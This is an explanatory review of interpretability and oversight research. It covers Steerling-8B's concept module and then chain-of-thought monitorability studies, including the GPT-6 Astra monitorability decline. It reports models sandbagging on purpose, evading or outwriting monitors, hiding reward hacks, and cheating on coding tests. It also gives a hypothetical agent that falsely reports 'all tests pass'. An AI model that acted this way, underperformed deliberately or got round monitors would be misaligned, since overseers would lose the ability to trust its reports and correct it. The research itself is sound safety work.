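Madsen and colleagues needed concept labels for over a trillion tokens, so they built Atlas, a system that uses language models to write a list of concepts and label text with them. They began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. Because long documents often change subject, they split the documents into 44 million chunks of around 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, then wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk. Its tags for a passage about fishing in a Pokémon cartoon included "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques".

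This produced 14 million different tags, many of them near-duplicates such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The researchers grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. They used Mistral Small to name the rest, then merged similar ones. The final list has 33,732 labels, including about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for categories relevant to AI alignment, which the researchers drew up separately. Nearly all the other labels are topics, and science accounts for 38 percent of the full list.

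Finally, the researchers trained a smaller model, the annotator, to apply the labels to new text and ran it on about 11 billion chunks. Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels. On a relevance scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present, the original tags averaged 3.62 and the annotator's labels for unfamiliar chunks averaged 2.94. The researchers counted any rating of 2 or higher as a success, although 2 can mean only a superficial connection.

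Mistral Small gave these ratings, so it was grading labels derived from its own tags. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher, but they checked only samples of 50 chunks.

### What people made of the labels

A language model can give a meaningless cluster a convincing name, so the researchers also ran a study with people. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest lift:

lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*)

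Lift is how often word *w* appears in chunks labelled with concept *c*, divided by how often it appears in all chunks. A word that makes up 2 in every 1,000 words in the labelled chunks, but 1 in 100,000 overall, has a lift of 200.

Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the labels and wrote their own names for the concepts. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses, borderline in 27 percent and incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from.

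| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

Atlas names text at least as well as these participants did, though the second test covered only one concept in a thousand. The study also tested the library, not Steerling-8B. A label can describe a set of passages well even if the part of the model trained on them also encodes something else.

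### Splitting one token's score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. For each token, its 32 layers produce a final list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. This list goes through the concept module before it reaches the output layer, a step that ordinary models don't have.

Two small networks in the module read *h*. One gives each of the 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. The other does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and whose meanings form during training. Every concept also has a direction, which is another list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies the directions by their activations and adds them up:

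h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + (u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …) + ε

Each *k* is a known concept's activation and *K* is its direction, while *u* and *U* are the activation and direction of a discovered concept. The remainder ε is the difference between *h* and the sum of the concepts' contributions. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can contribute to each token.

The output layer multiplies *h* by a fixed list of weights for each candidate token and adds up the results. A token's score is therefore the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Suppose the model is considering "judge" as the next word in a news report:

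| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "court rulings" | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Known concept "formal tone" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A discovered concept | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Remainder | | | −0.7 |
| Score for "judge" | | | 4.8 |

If someone sets "court rulings" to zero and leaves everything else alone, the score falls by exactly 3.6, to 1.2. This meets the requirement that people can predict an edit's effect, at least on one token's score.

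But including the remainder makes the module's output identical to *h*, as Madsen and colleagues note, so the sum is exact whatever the concepts are. One could give every concept a random activation, recalculate the remainder and get exactly the same text. Evidence that the model relies on its concepts therefore has to come from how small the remainder is and how well the model works without it, not from the exact sum. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026), which translates the design into a diagram and 33 lines of code, classes Steerling-8B as a residual model.

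The remainder was added later. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a module without one, in which every prediction had to go through known or discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a model of about 1.5 billion weights and kept the remainder. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a text, accuracy levelled off at about 31 percent without the remainder and was 36 percent with it. Guessing would score 25 percent, so removing the remainder erased roughly half of the model's gain over guessing.

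### How training ties concepts to labels

The labels apply to whole chunks and do not show which words express a concept. The training program therefore calculates the probability that a concept appears at least once:

P(chunk) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where each *k* is now the same concept's activation at a different masked token. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.78. One strong activation anywhere in the chunk is enough, so the labels offer little guidance on which particular words a concept should respond to.

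Early in training, the researchers gave the output layer the true labels instead of the model's own concept predictions. They gradually mixed in more of the predictions until, by the end, the model used only those. In a trial with a smaller model, they removed the true labels completely during the main training stage. The model's language ability was unaffected, but the words that each concept promoted matched the concept's label much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. Ordinary training to predict text evidently does little to keep the concepts matched to their labels.

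Other parts of the training keep the remainder small. Training randomly drops the remainder, so the model learns not to depend on it. It also trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what is left of *h* after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts, and penalises them for overlapping with the known ones.

### How much the named concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs:

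share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

For "judge", this is (3.9 + 1.6) / (3.9 + 1.6 + 0.7), or 89 percent. Across real text, the average was 87.6 percent for the base model and 89.3 percent after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gave a share of over 84 percent and reported that removing the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The removal test is better evidence than the exact sum because the model actually ran without part of *h*.

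But the formula counts known and discovered concepts together. If the known concepts had contributed 1.6 to "judge" and the discovered one 3.9, the share would still be 89 percent. Training pushes the discovered concepts to reproduce everything the labels leave out, so a small remainder shows only that they do this well. These figures therefore don't measure how much the model relies on the known concepts. To measure that, one could remove both the discovered concepts and the remainder and test how well the model still writes.

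The remainder can also decide between two words even when it contributes less to each score than the concepts do. Suppose "jury" gets the same 5.5 from concepts as "judge", but −1.2 from the remainder. "Jury" then scores 4.3 and "judge" scores 4.8, so "judge" wins only because of the remainder. An overseer who looked only at the largest contributions would miss this.

Three-quarters of Steerling-8B's concepts are discovered ones, and some of these are meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken text encoding. But the company had to find and name these after training, which is post-hoc interpretability. Discovered concepts have an advantage over the directions a sparse autoencoder finds, because the model's own module computes them and their contributions are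 exact. Their names still need the same checks as any other post-hoc explanation.

### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the module becomes more of a burden as models grow. They trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without concepts, at several sizes and computing budgets. For each budget, they estimated the lowest loss that a model of the best size could reach and fitted a curve:

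L = a × C^α

Here *C* is the amount of computing, *L* is the loss and *a* and α are fitted numbers.

| Family | α | Fall in loss for ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 13% |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 15% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% |

The researchers conclude that adding concepts makes a model worse by a small, fixed amount that does not grow with scale. Taken literally, their results imply that the concept models improve faster with size and would eventually overtake the others, but the researchers think this is an illusion. The list of concepts is the same length at every size, so the concept module makes up 89 percent of the smallest model's weights but only about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's. The smallest concept models do unusually badly because the module takes up so much of them, which makes the later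 improvement look steep.

The results support the claim that the loss penalty from the concept bottleneck does not grow with scale, but over a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The concept models used to fit the curves were trained with between 10¹⁹ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, about a thirtyfold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², nearly 250 times as many as the largest of them. A more flexible curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, which means it gave correct tokens roughly 10 percent less probability than forecast. That is reasonably accurate for such a large extrapolation, but measuring the penalty itself would require comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model trained without concepts.

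The researchers also used the small models to forecast four measures of interpretability. All four improved with more computing in both kinds of concept model. The table shows the forecasts for Steerling-8B and its results after each stage of training. Mid-training was a shorter stage with better data and more emphasis on concepts.

| Measure | Forecast | Main training | Mid-training | Instruction training |
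|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.157 | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of score from concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between labels and promoted words, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low error in predicting concepts is weak evidence that the module predicts them well, because the annotator gave each unfamiliar chunk only about eight of the 33,732 labels. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.002. The company's release announcement gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2 percent, which is the chance that the module rates a present concept above an absent one. But if this rate held within a single passage, about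 1,300 absent concepts would on average outrank each present one, because the list is so long.

Overlap was the least stable measure. It rose sharply in the last third of the main training stage, when training masked most of the text and relied more on the model's own concept predictions. The small trials had shown no sign of this rise. Mid-training reduced the overlap, but instruction training raised it to its highest recorded level. The forecast is also uncertain, since a second curve, which treats model size and training data separately, predicted 0.624 instead of 2.157. The overlap measure detects only linear relationships. Leakage scores for image classifiers test whether a concept carries information that its label leaves out, but none of the four measures here does.

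### Benchmarks beside other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The figures are average percentages across seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
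| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scored about 11 percent below the average of its peers, a respectable result given the difference in computing. After instruction training, the gap was 26 percent. The researchers call both versions competitive for the computing they used, but that description fits the base model much better. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the table doesn't show how much the concept module itself affected the scores.

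### Steering the model by its concepts

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, the researchers add the concept's direction to the activations in a range of layers before the module, whereas the "judge" example edits an activation inside the module. The later layers can transform the added direction in complicated ways, so the exact sum no longer predicts the result.

The steering test used 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral Small rated how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it was written, both from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

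| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Putting the concepts on the path to the output was not enough to make them good controls. Steering brought out a concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was worse. After the main training stage, about a third of concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The researchers concluded that the model had no way to respond to steering of this kind because it had never encountered it in training.

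The researchers therefore added short phases to mid-training that taught the model to activate a concept when its direction was added and to use words typical of that concept. This improved both scores and, in a smaller trial, barely changed results on general benchmarks. Even so, steering only about matched prompting on the combined score, and the researchers had measured prompting on the earlier version of the model.

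Suppressing a concept needs an extra step. Simply subtracting a concept's effect from every token's score also raises the score of any token the concept had been holding back. When the researchers did this with "academic and commercial publishing", it promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now use

new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

where *a* is the concept's effect on that token and *s* is the strength of suppression. This lowers only the tokens that the concept promotes. The method also pushes the earlier activations away from the concept, but the step at the output works much like a filter on vocabulary, and a model might still express the same idea in other words.

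Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using these tools for oversight. An auditor identifies the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppresses those concepts without retraining the model. This would be useful when someone has already noticed the harmful output and the relevant concepts have accurate names, but it is less clear how it would help an overseer find undetected misconduct.

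### What the last step reveals

The concept module comes after nearly all of the model's computation, so it cannot show how the earlier layers came to activate a concept. This seriously limits what an overseer can learn about motives. Suppose a coding agent with this design writes "all tests pass" after a test has failed. The active concepts might be "software testing" and "progress reports", which would be just as active if the statement were true. Earlier layers may have represented the failed test and a reason to hide it, but by the end only information that helps choose the next words needs to remain. In Claude, unspoken steps such as "spider" appeared in the middle layers. If Steerling-8B is similar, its module comes too late to reveal such steps reliably.

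A related weakness is that the labels mostly describe what a passage is about. A concept learned from passages labelled "fraud" should respond to discussions of fraud, but it may miss a fraudulent invoice that never mentions the subject. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their list consists mostly of topics and suggest that future versions could use lists that grow and adapt.

One of Steerling-8B's two other tools estimates how much each word in the prompt affected the output. It starts from a masked word, moves in small steps to the real one and adds up the effects on the score. Ismail and colleagues used the same method to find which words activated a concept. The method links the prompt to the concept but doesn't show the reasoning in between.

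The other tool searches the training data for passages that resemble the output. The release announcement described this as tracing an output to the training data that "drove" it, but the August paper does not claim that the passages influenced the model.

### Outside tests

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. Its own staff ran the experiments described above, and in June 2026 it launched Clarity, a product that gives users access to Steerling-8B. There has been little independent work so far. Barbiero, whom Madsen and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, describes the architecture but does not test the model's behaviour. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige reports examining the model and running it on a local computer, which at least confirms that outsiders can use it.

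A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The objection is partly right. The concepts' contributions make up most of each score, and the model still does well on several benchmarks without the rest, but nobody has shown that the named concepts, as opposed to the discovered ones, are responsible for these results.

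Guide Labs released the model's weights and the code to run it, but not the code to train it. Outsiders would find it hard, then, to train a matching model without concepts, or to check whether a second training run gives the concepts the same meanings. But they could use the released model to measure how much of its ability remains when only the named concepts are switched on.

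## Whether written reasoning stays informative as models change

Steerling-8B's labels stay the same once training ends, but each new reasoning model can differ in how much of its work it writes down and how plainly. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether someone who reads the reasoning can still tell what the model is doing. OpenAI published a broad set of such tests in December 2025, with mostly encouraging results, but less than a year later its researchers concluded that monitoring will get harder.

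### Three kinds of test

To test a monitor, researchers need cases where they already know something about what the model did. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues get such cases in three ways.

In an intervention test, researchers run a model on the same task with and without an extra piece of information. For example, one version of a cybersecurity question includes a warning that the model will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of the subject. The researchers can't tell whether any single wrong answer was deliberate, so they compare error rates over many runs. If wrong answers are more common with the warning, the warning must have caused the increase, and a monitor should find traces of its influence in the reasoning. In one run the model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." The researchers tell the monitor that the model saw the warning in both versions,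 so the monitor can judge only by the model's output.

Process tests use problems that only a few methods can solve. If a mathematics problem requires a particular theorem and the model answers correctly, it must have used that theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence of this in the reasoning. Outcome-property tests use tasks whose result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes every check, the model must have cheated, and researchers test whether a monitor can detect the cheating from the reasoning.

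### How the score works

Guan and colleagues multiply two rates:

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate is the share of honest runs that it doesn't flag. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs out of 1,000, and the monitor flags 80 of those along with 45 of the 900 honest ones. The rates are 0.80 and 0.95, and the score is their product, 0.76. Flagging runs by coin toss would score 0.25. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 90 percent of the runs correctly but score zero.

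The score does not depend on how often a model misbehaves, which matters when researchers compare models with different habits. If both rates are 0.99, the score is 0.99², or 0.9801, whether cheating is common or rare. F1, a more common measure, combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. With the same two rates, F1 would be 0.99 if half the runs involved cheating but only about 0.66 if one in a hundred did. The lower F1 reflects the fact that half of all flags would then be false alarms, which overseers care about and could not tell from a score of 0.98.

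### Reading the reasoning and watching the actions

The full set in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. GPT-5 Thinking was the monitor in most of them. Guan and colleagues compared monitors that saw only the written reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

Monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers did only moderately well. Monitors that saw only its reasoning did far better at every level of reasoning effort, and those that saw everything did best overall. Giving a weak monitor more time to think also helped more when it could read the model's reasoning, which is encouraging for overseeing strong models with weaker, trusted ones.

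The advantage was not universal. Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a set of ethical judgments used to test whether a model's reasoning shows when it is trying to please the user. They also did badly when the model wrote little, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can therefore be easier to oversee than a large, about equally capable model that reasons briefly.

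Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything suspicious, improved monitoring further. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the model wrote before replying, rather than from the reply itself. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model's ungraded reasoning may reveal things that its answers leave out.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are not many, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that early gains of this kind depend strongly on the training data. Guan, Wang and colleagues have since released most of the test data and the scoring code (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026), so other developers can repeat the measurements on their own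 models.

### How much control models had in early 2026

Monitors would become less reliable if models could shape their written reasoning at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, measured this ability indirectly. The researchers made more than 13,000 tasks by taking questions from existing benchmarks and adding an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters. A model's controllability is the share of its reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

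Thirteen models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent on controllability. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding was not the problem. Controllability was somewhat higher in larger models but fell as models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability by at most four percentage points, according to The Decoder.

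OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. But its researchers did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low, and they proposed publishing controllability scores with each new model as an early warning. The task is also an indirect test, because a model's success or failure at writing in lower case on request does not show whether it can keep a plan out of its reasoning.

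Other results soon suggested that low control was not a fixed property of reasoning models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, trained open models on examples of reasoning that followed instructions and found that the models became better at following them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed this when the model came out because the test did not yet exist.

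### The dispute over Astra's design

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information, relying on an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, which means looping the model's layers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the alarm that followed. A model that does more work in each pass has less need to write out its reasoning, and its developer gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

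Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He wanted to prevent confused press coverage from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also conceded that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, for reasons he said were unrelated to architecture. IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, contains a fuller text of his reply.

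Critics could accept the figure and still object. According to Fortune (2026), several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, raised this concern with Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Some researchers think no company should weaken monitorability even slightly to improve performance. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had helped write the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

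If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from designs that feed activations back at every token, though depth does not measure how much a model accomplishes in each pass.

### The decline in the system card

Two days later, OpenAI released the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which lists lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, among the most important facts about the launch. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as stating that monitors with access to everything, not only the reasoning, also did significantly worse at most output lengths.

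The card includes results from the UK AISI's pre-release tests of Astra. The first row of the table gives the length of competition mathematics problem each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The last row comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which it told the models to fail some questions on purpose and avoid detection.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
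| Mathematics without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the reasoning followed | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate failures that a monitor caught from the reasoning | nearly 100% | below 11% |

AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the first figure. If a good part of the increase is real, Astra is a clear example of a model that can do much more than older models without writing out its reasoning, even though Pachocki says its depth is close to theirs.

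The controllability figures can't be compared with those from March because the tests differ, but OpenAI's own measurements also rose sharply. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Control still weakened as the reasoning got longer.

AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, though it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Outside testers relied on summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80 percent of these were missing in some long cybersecurity runs. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it makes no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

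### What the adversarial tests measured

OpenAI's more alarming results come from tests in which it told Astra to misbehave. In one, Astra attacked a decoy data store when instructed to, but rarely otherwise. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions still caught them all.

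Actions are less useful as evidence when a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent when told to. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so the reasoning may be the only evidence. The first layer of OpenAI's deployed monitoring system read full transcripts of these runs, without the instruction to underperform, and caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

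Sandbagging could also distort the monitorability tests. On impossible coding tasks, monitors caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable than when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. GPT-5.6 Sol's results barely changed. Astra didn't become more monitorable than usual when asked, so this test gave no sign that it can inflate its score on request. But if a model were easier to monitor in tests than in use, an evaluator would overestimate how well it could be monitored in use.

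Another experiment supports the case for written reasoning. OpenAI gave the models a programming job and a secret mathematics problem, chosen so that Astra would need 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output to solve it. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI therefore thinks its monitors would probably detect any complex misconduct for which Astra needs written reasoning. This is what Korbak and colleagues would predict. The test somewhat favoured the monitor, which was told to look for irrelevant mathematics. An overseer would not usually know the subject of a hidden task, and reasoning that helps with misconduct may look like ordinary work.

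OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, less visible misbehaviour or both, and the decline in monitorability makes it harder to tell which. OpenAI later added a note to the card saying that readers should consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting an absence of observed failures.

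The company responded by applying misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had promised additional monitoring of written reasoning on the day of The Information's report. More monitoring will catch more of what is visible, but it cannot recover reasoning the model never wrote.

### Causes across a model's development

In the September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was steadily diminishing. On 10 November, OpenAI published a study of the possible causes. Its researchers, including Pachocki, examined four parts of a model's development: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models. As proxies for monitorability, they tracked how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it controls what it writes.

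Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to reason without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, since a model that could reason silently or adjust its text may not do so. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

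The finding on pretraining is the hardest for developers to act on. The study measured pretraining by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Companies can avoid recurrent layers, but they can hardly stop making their models better at predicting text, since that is the purpose of pretraining. draganover argues that changes in architecture can add to the effect, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning.

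The reinforcement learning result complicates the reassuring result from March, in which control fell as training went on. That experiment followed a small model that learned only mathematics, so its result may not hold for the way companies train their largest models. The finding about architecture also qualifies Pachocki's statement that the causes lay elsewhere, at least for models in general. OpenAI maintains that recurrence did not cause Astra's decline, and outsiders cannot check this without access to the design.

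Comparing companies is also hard. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much the reasoning helps the monitors. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

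OpenAI and other developers try not to grade written reasoning. Google DeepMind measured the effect of grading it in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng quotes the figures on reward hacking from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task.

Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent, while hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning during training, and mentions of hacking stayed about constant. The comparison is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though it rests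 on one small run of each kind.

Training pressure on written reasoning does not always have a visible effect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure would damage monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

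### Training monitorability back

A team led by Usman Anwar and Tim Bakker tried to reverse such damage in October 2026. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For a prompt *x*, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for reasoning *z* with output *o* is

r = (1/|o|) × [log P(o | x, z) − log P̄(o | x)]

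where |o| is the length of the output in tokens and P̄ is the average probability of that output over all the pieces of reasoning for the prompt. Suppose there are four, and the model gives an output a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, and the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98 with natural logarithms. If all four probabilities were equal, the reasoning would reveal nothing about the output beyond what the prompt did, and the reward would be zero.

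The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, so the model can't easily earn the reward by giving its words private meanings. The training uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular one.

The researchers tested the method on models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. One was a small coding model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. Another was a customer-support model that had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects and to expect a monitor. The last row shows the rate of misconduct multiplied by the share of it that the monitor missed.

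| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Support model, before | Support model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with misconduct | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Misconduct the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Runs with undetected misconduct | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The support model's misconduct rates cover only cases in which the product had a defect. Both models behaved better and became easier to monitor. The coding model wrote correct programs 48.6 percent of the time, up from 11.2 percent, mainly because it now produced the kind of reasoning that had always led it to correct code.

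The coding result is less impressive as a measure of monitoring alone. After the training, the monitor wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of honest runs, so OpenAI's score would be 0.374 × 0.961, or 0.36. That is far above the 0.01 before training but not much above the 0.25 a coin toss would score, although a coin toss would wrongly flag half of honest runs.

The third damaged model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to keep its reasoning short, which made it harder to monitor. On a set of science questions, the new training recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 percent of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the lost monitorability. Simply rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well for this model, but not for the coding model, where a monitor caught only 3.9 percent of the cheating in reasoning of the same average length.

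The method also helped with an undamaged model. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its true-positive and true-negative rates) rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent, even though the reasoning became shorter. Further checks suggested that the training had made the reasoning more faithful. For instance, before training, the coding model often described a general solution but wrote a program that worked only on the tests. After training, its description matched its program more often.

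The researchers worked with models much weaker than Astra, and they have not established how well the gains would hold up against determined evasion, particularly as models get better at unwritten reasoning. The reward can teach a model the habit of writing informative reasoning, but it does not make the model need to write, so overseers would still depend on the habit for tasks the model can complete without writing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites Gemini 4 Argon as a model that generally puts its reasoning into words but can withhold information when instructed to.

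## What the constraint costs in capability

Rewarding a model for informative reasoning is useful only while its developer keeps building models that reason in text. Developers will be less willing to do that if reasoning in text makes their models noticeably weaker, and the same is true of any other readable bottleneck. In concept models, researchers can measure the lost capability fairly directly by training similar networks with and without the concepts. For written reasoning, the loss is whatever a model would gain by carrying activations forward instead of words, so measuring it requires building a model that does this.

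### Why concept models lose accuracy

In Koh and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the bottleneck lowered accuracy in identifying birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, though it slightly improved the grading of X-rays. Espinosa Zarlenga points to three studies from 2023 and 2024 whose models do not depend on hand-labelled concepts, but by the studies' own figures, these models still tend to do worse than opaque networks.

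One cause of lost accuracy is an incomplete concept list. Suppose a classifier has to identify eight equally common species from two yes-or-no concepts. The concepts have only four combinations, so the classifier can be right at most half the time, even if it never misjudges a concept. A list is complete when I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that the input X adds almost no information about the label Y beyond what the concepts C provide. When Espinosa Zarlenga cut the list of bird concepts to 22, a model limited to those concepts scored about 26 percentage points lower than one that also had unnamed units. The photographs evidently contained much useful information that the 22 concepts left out.

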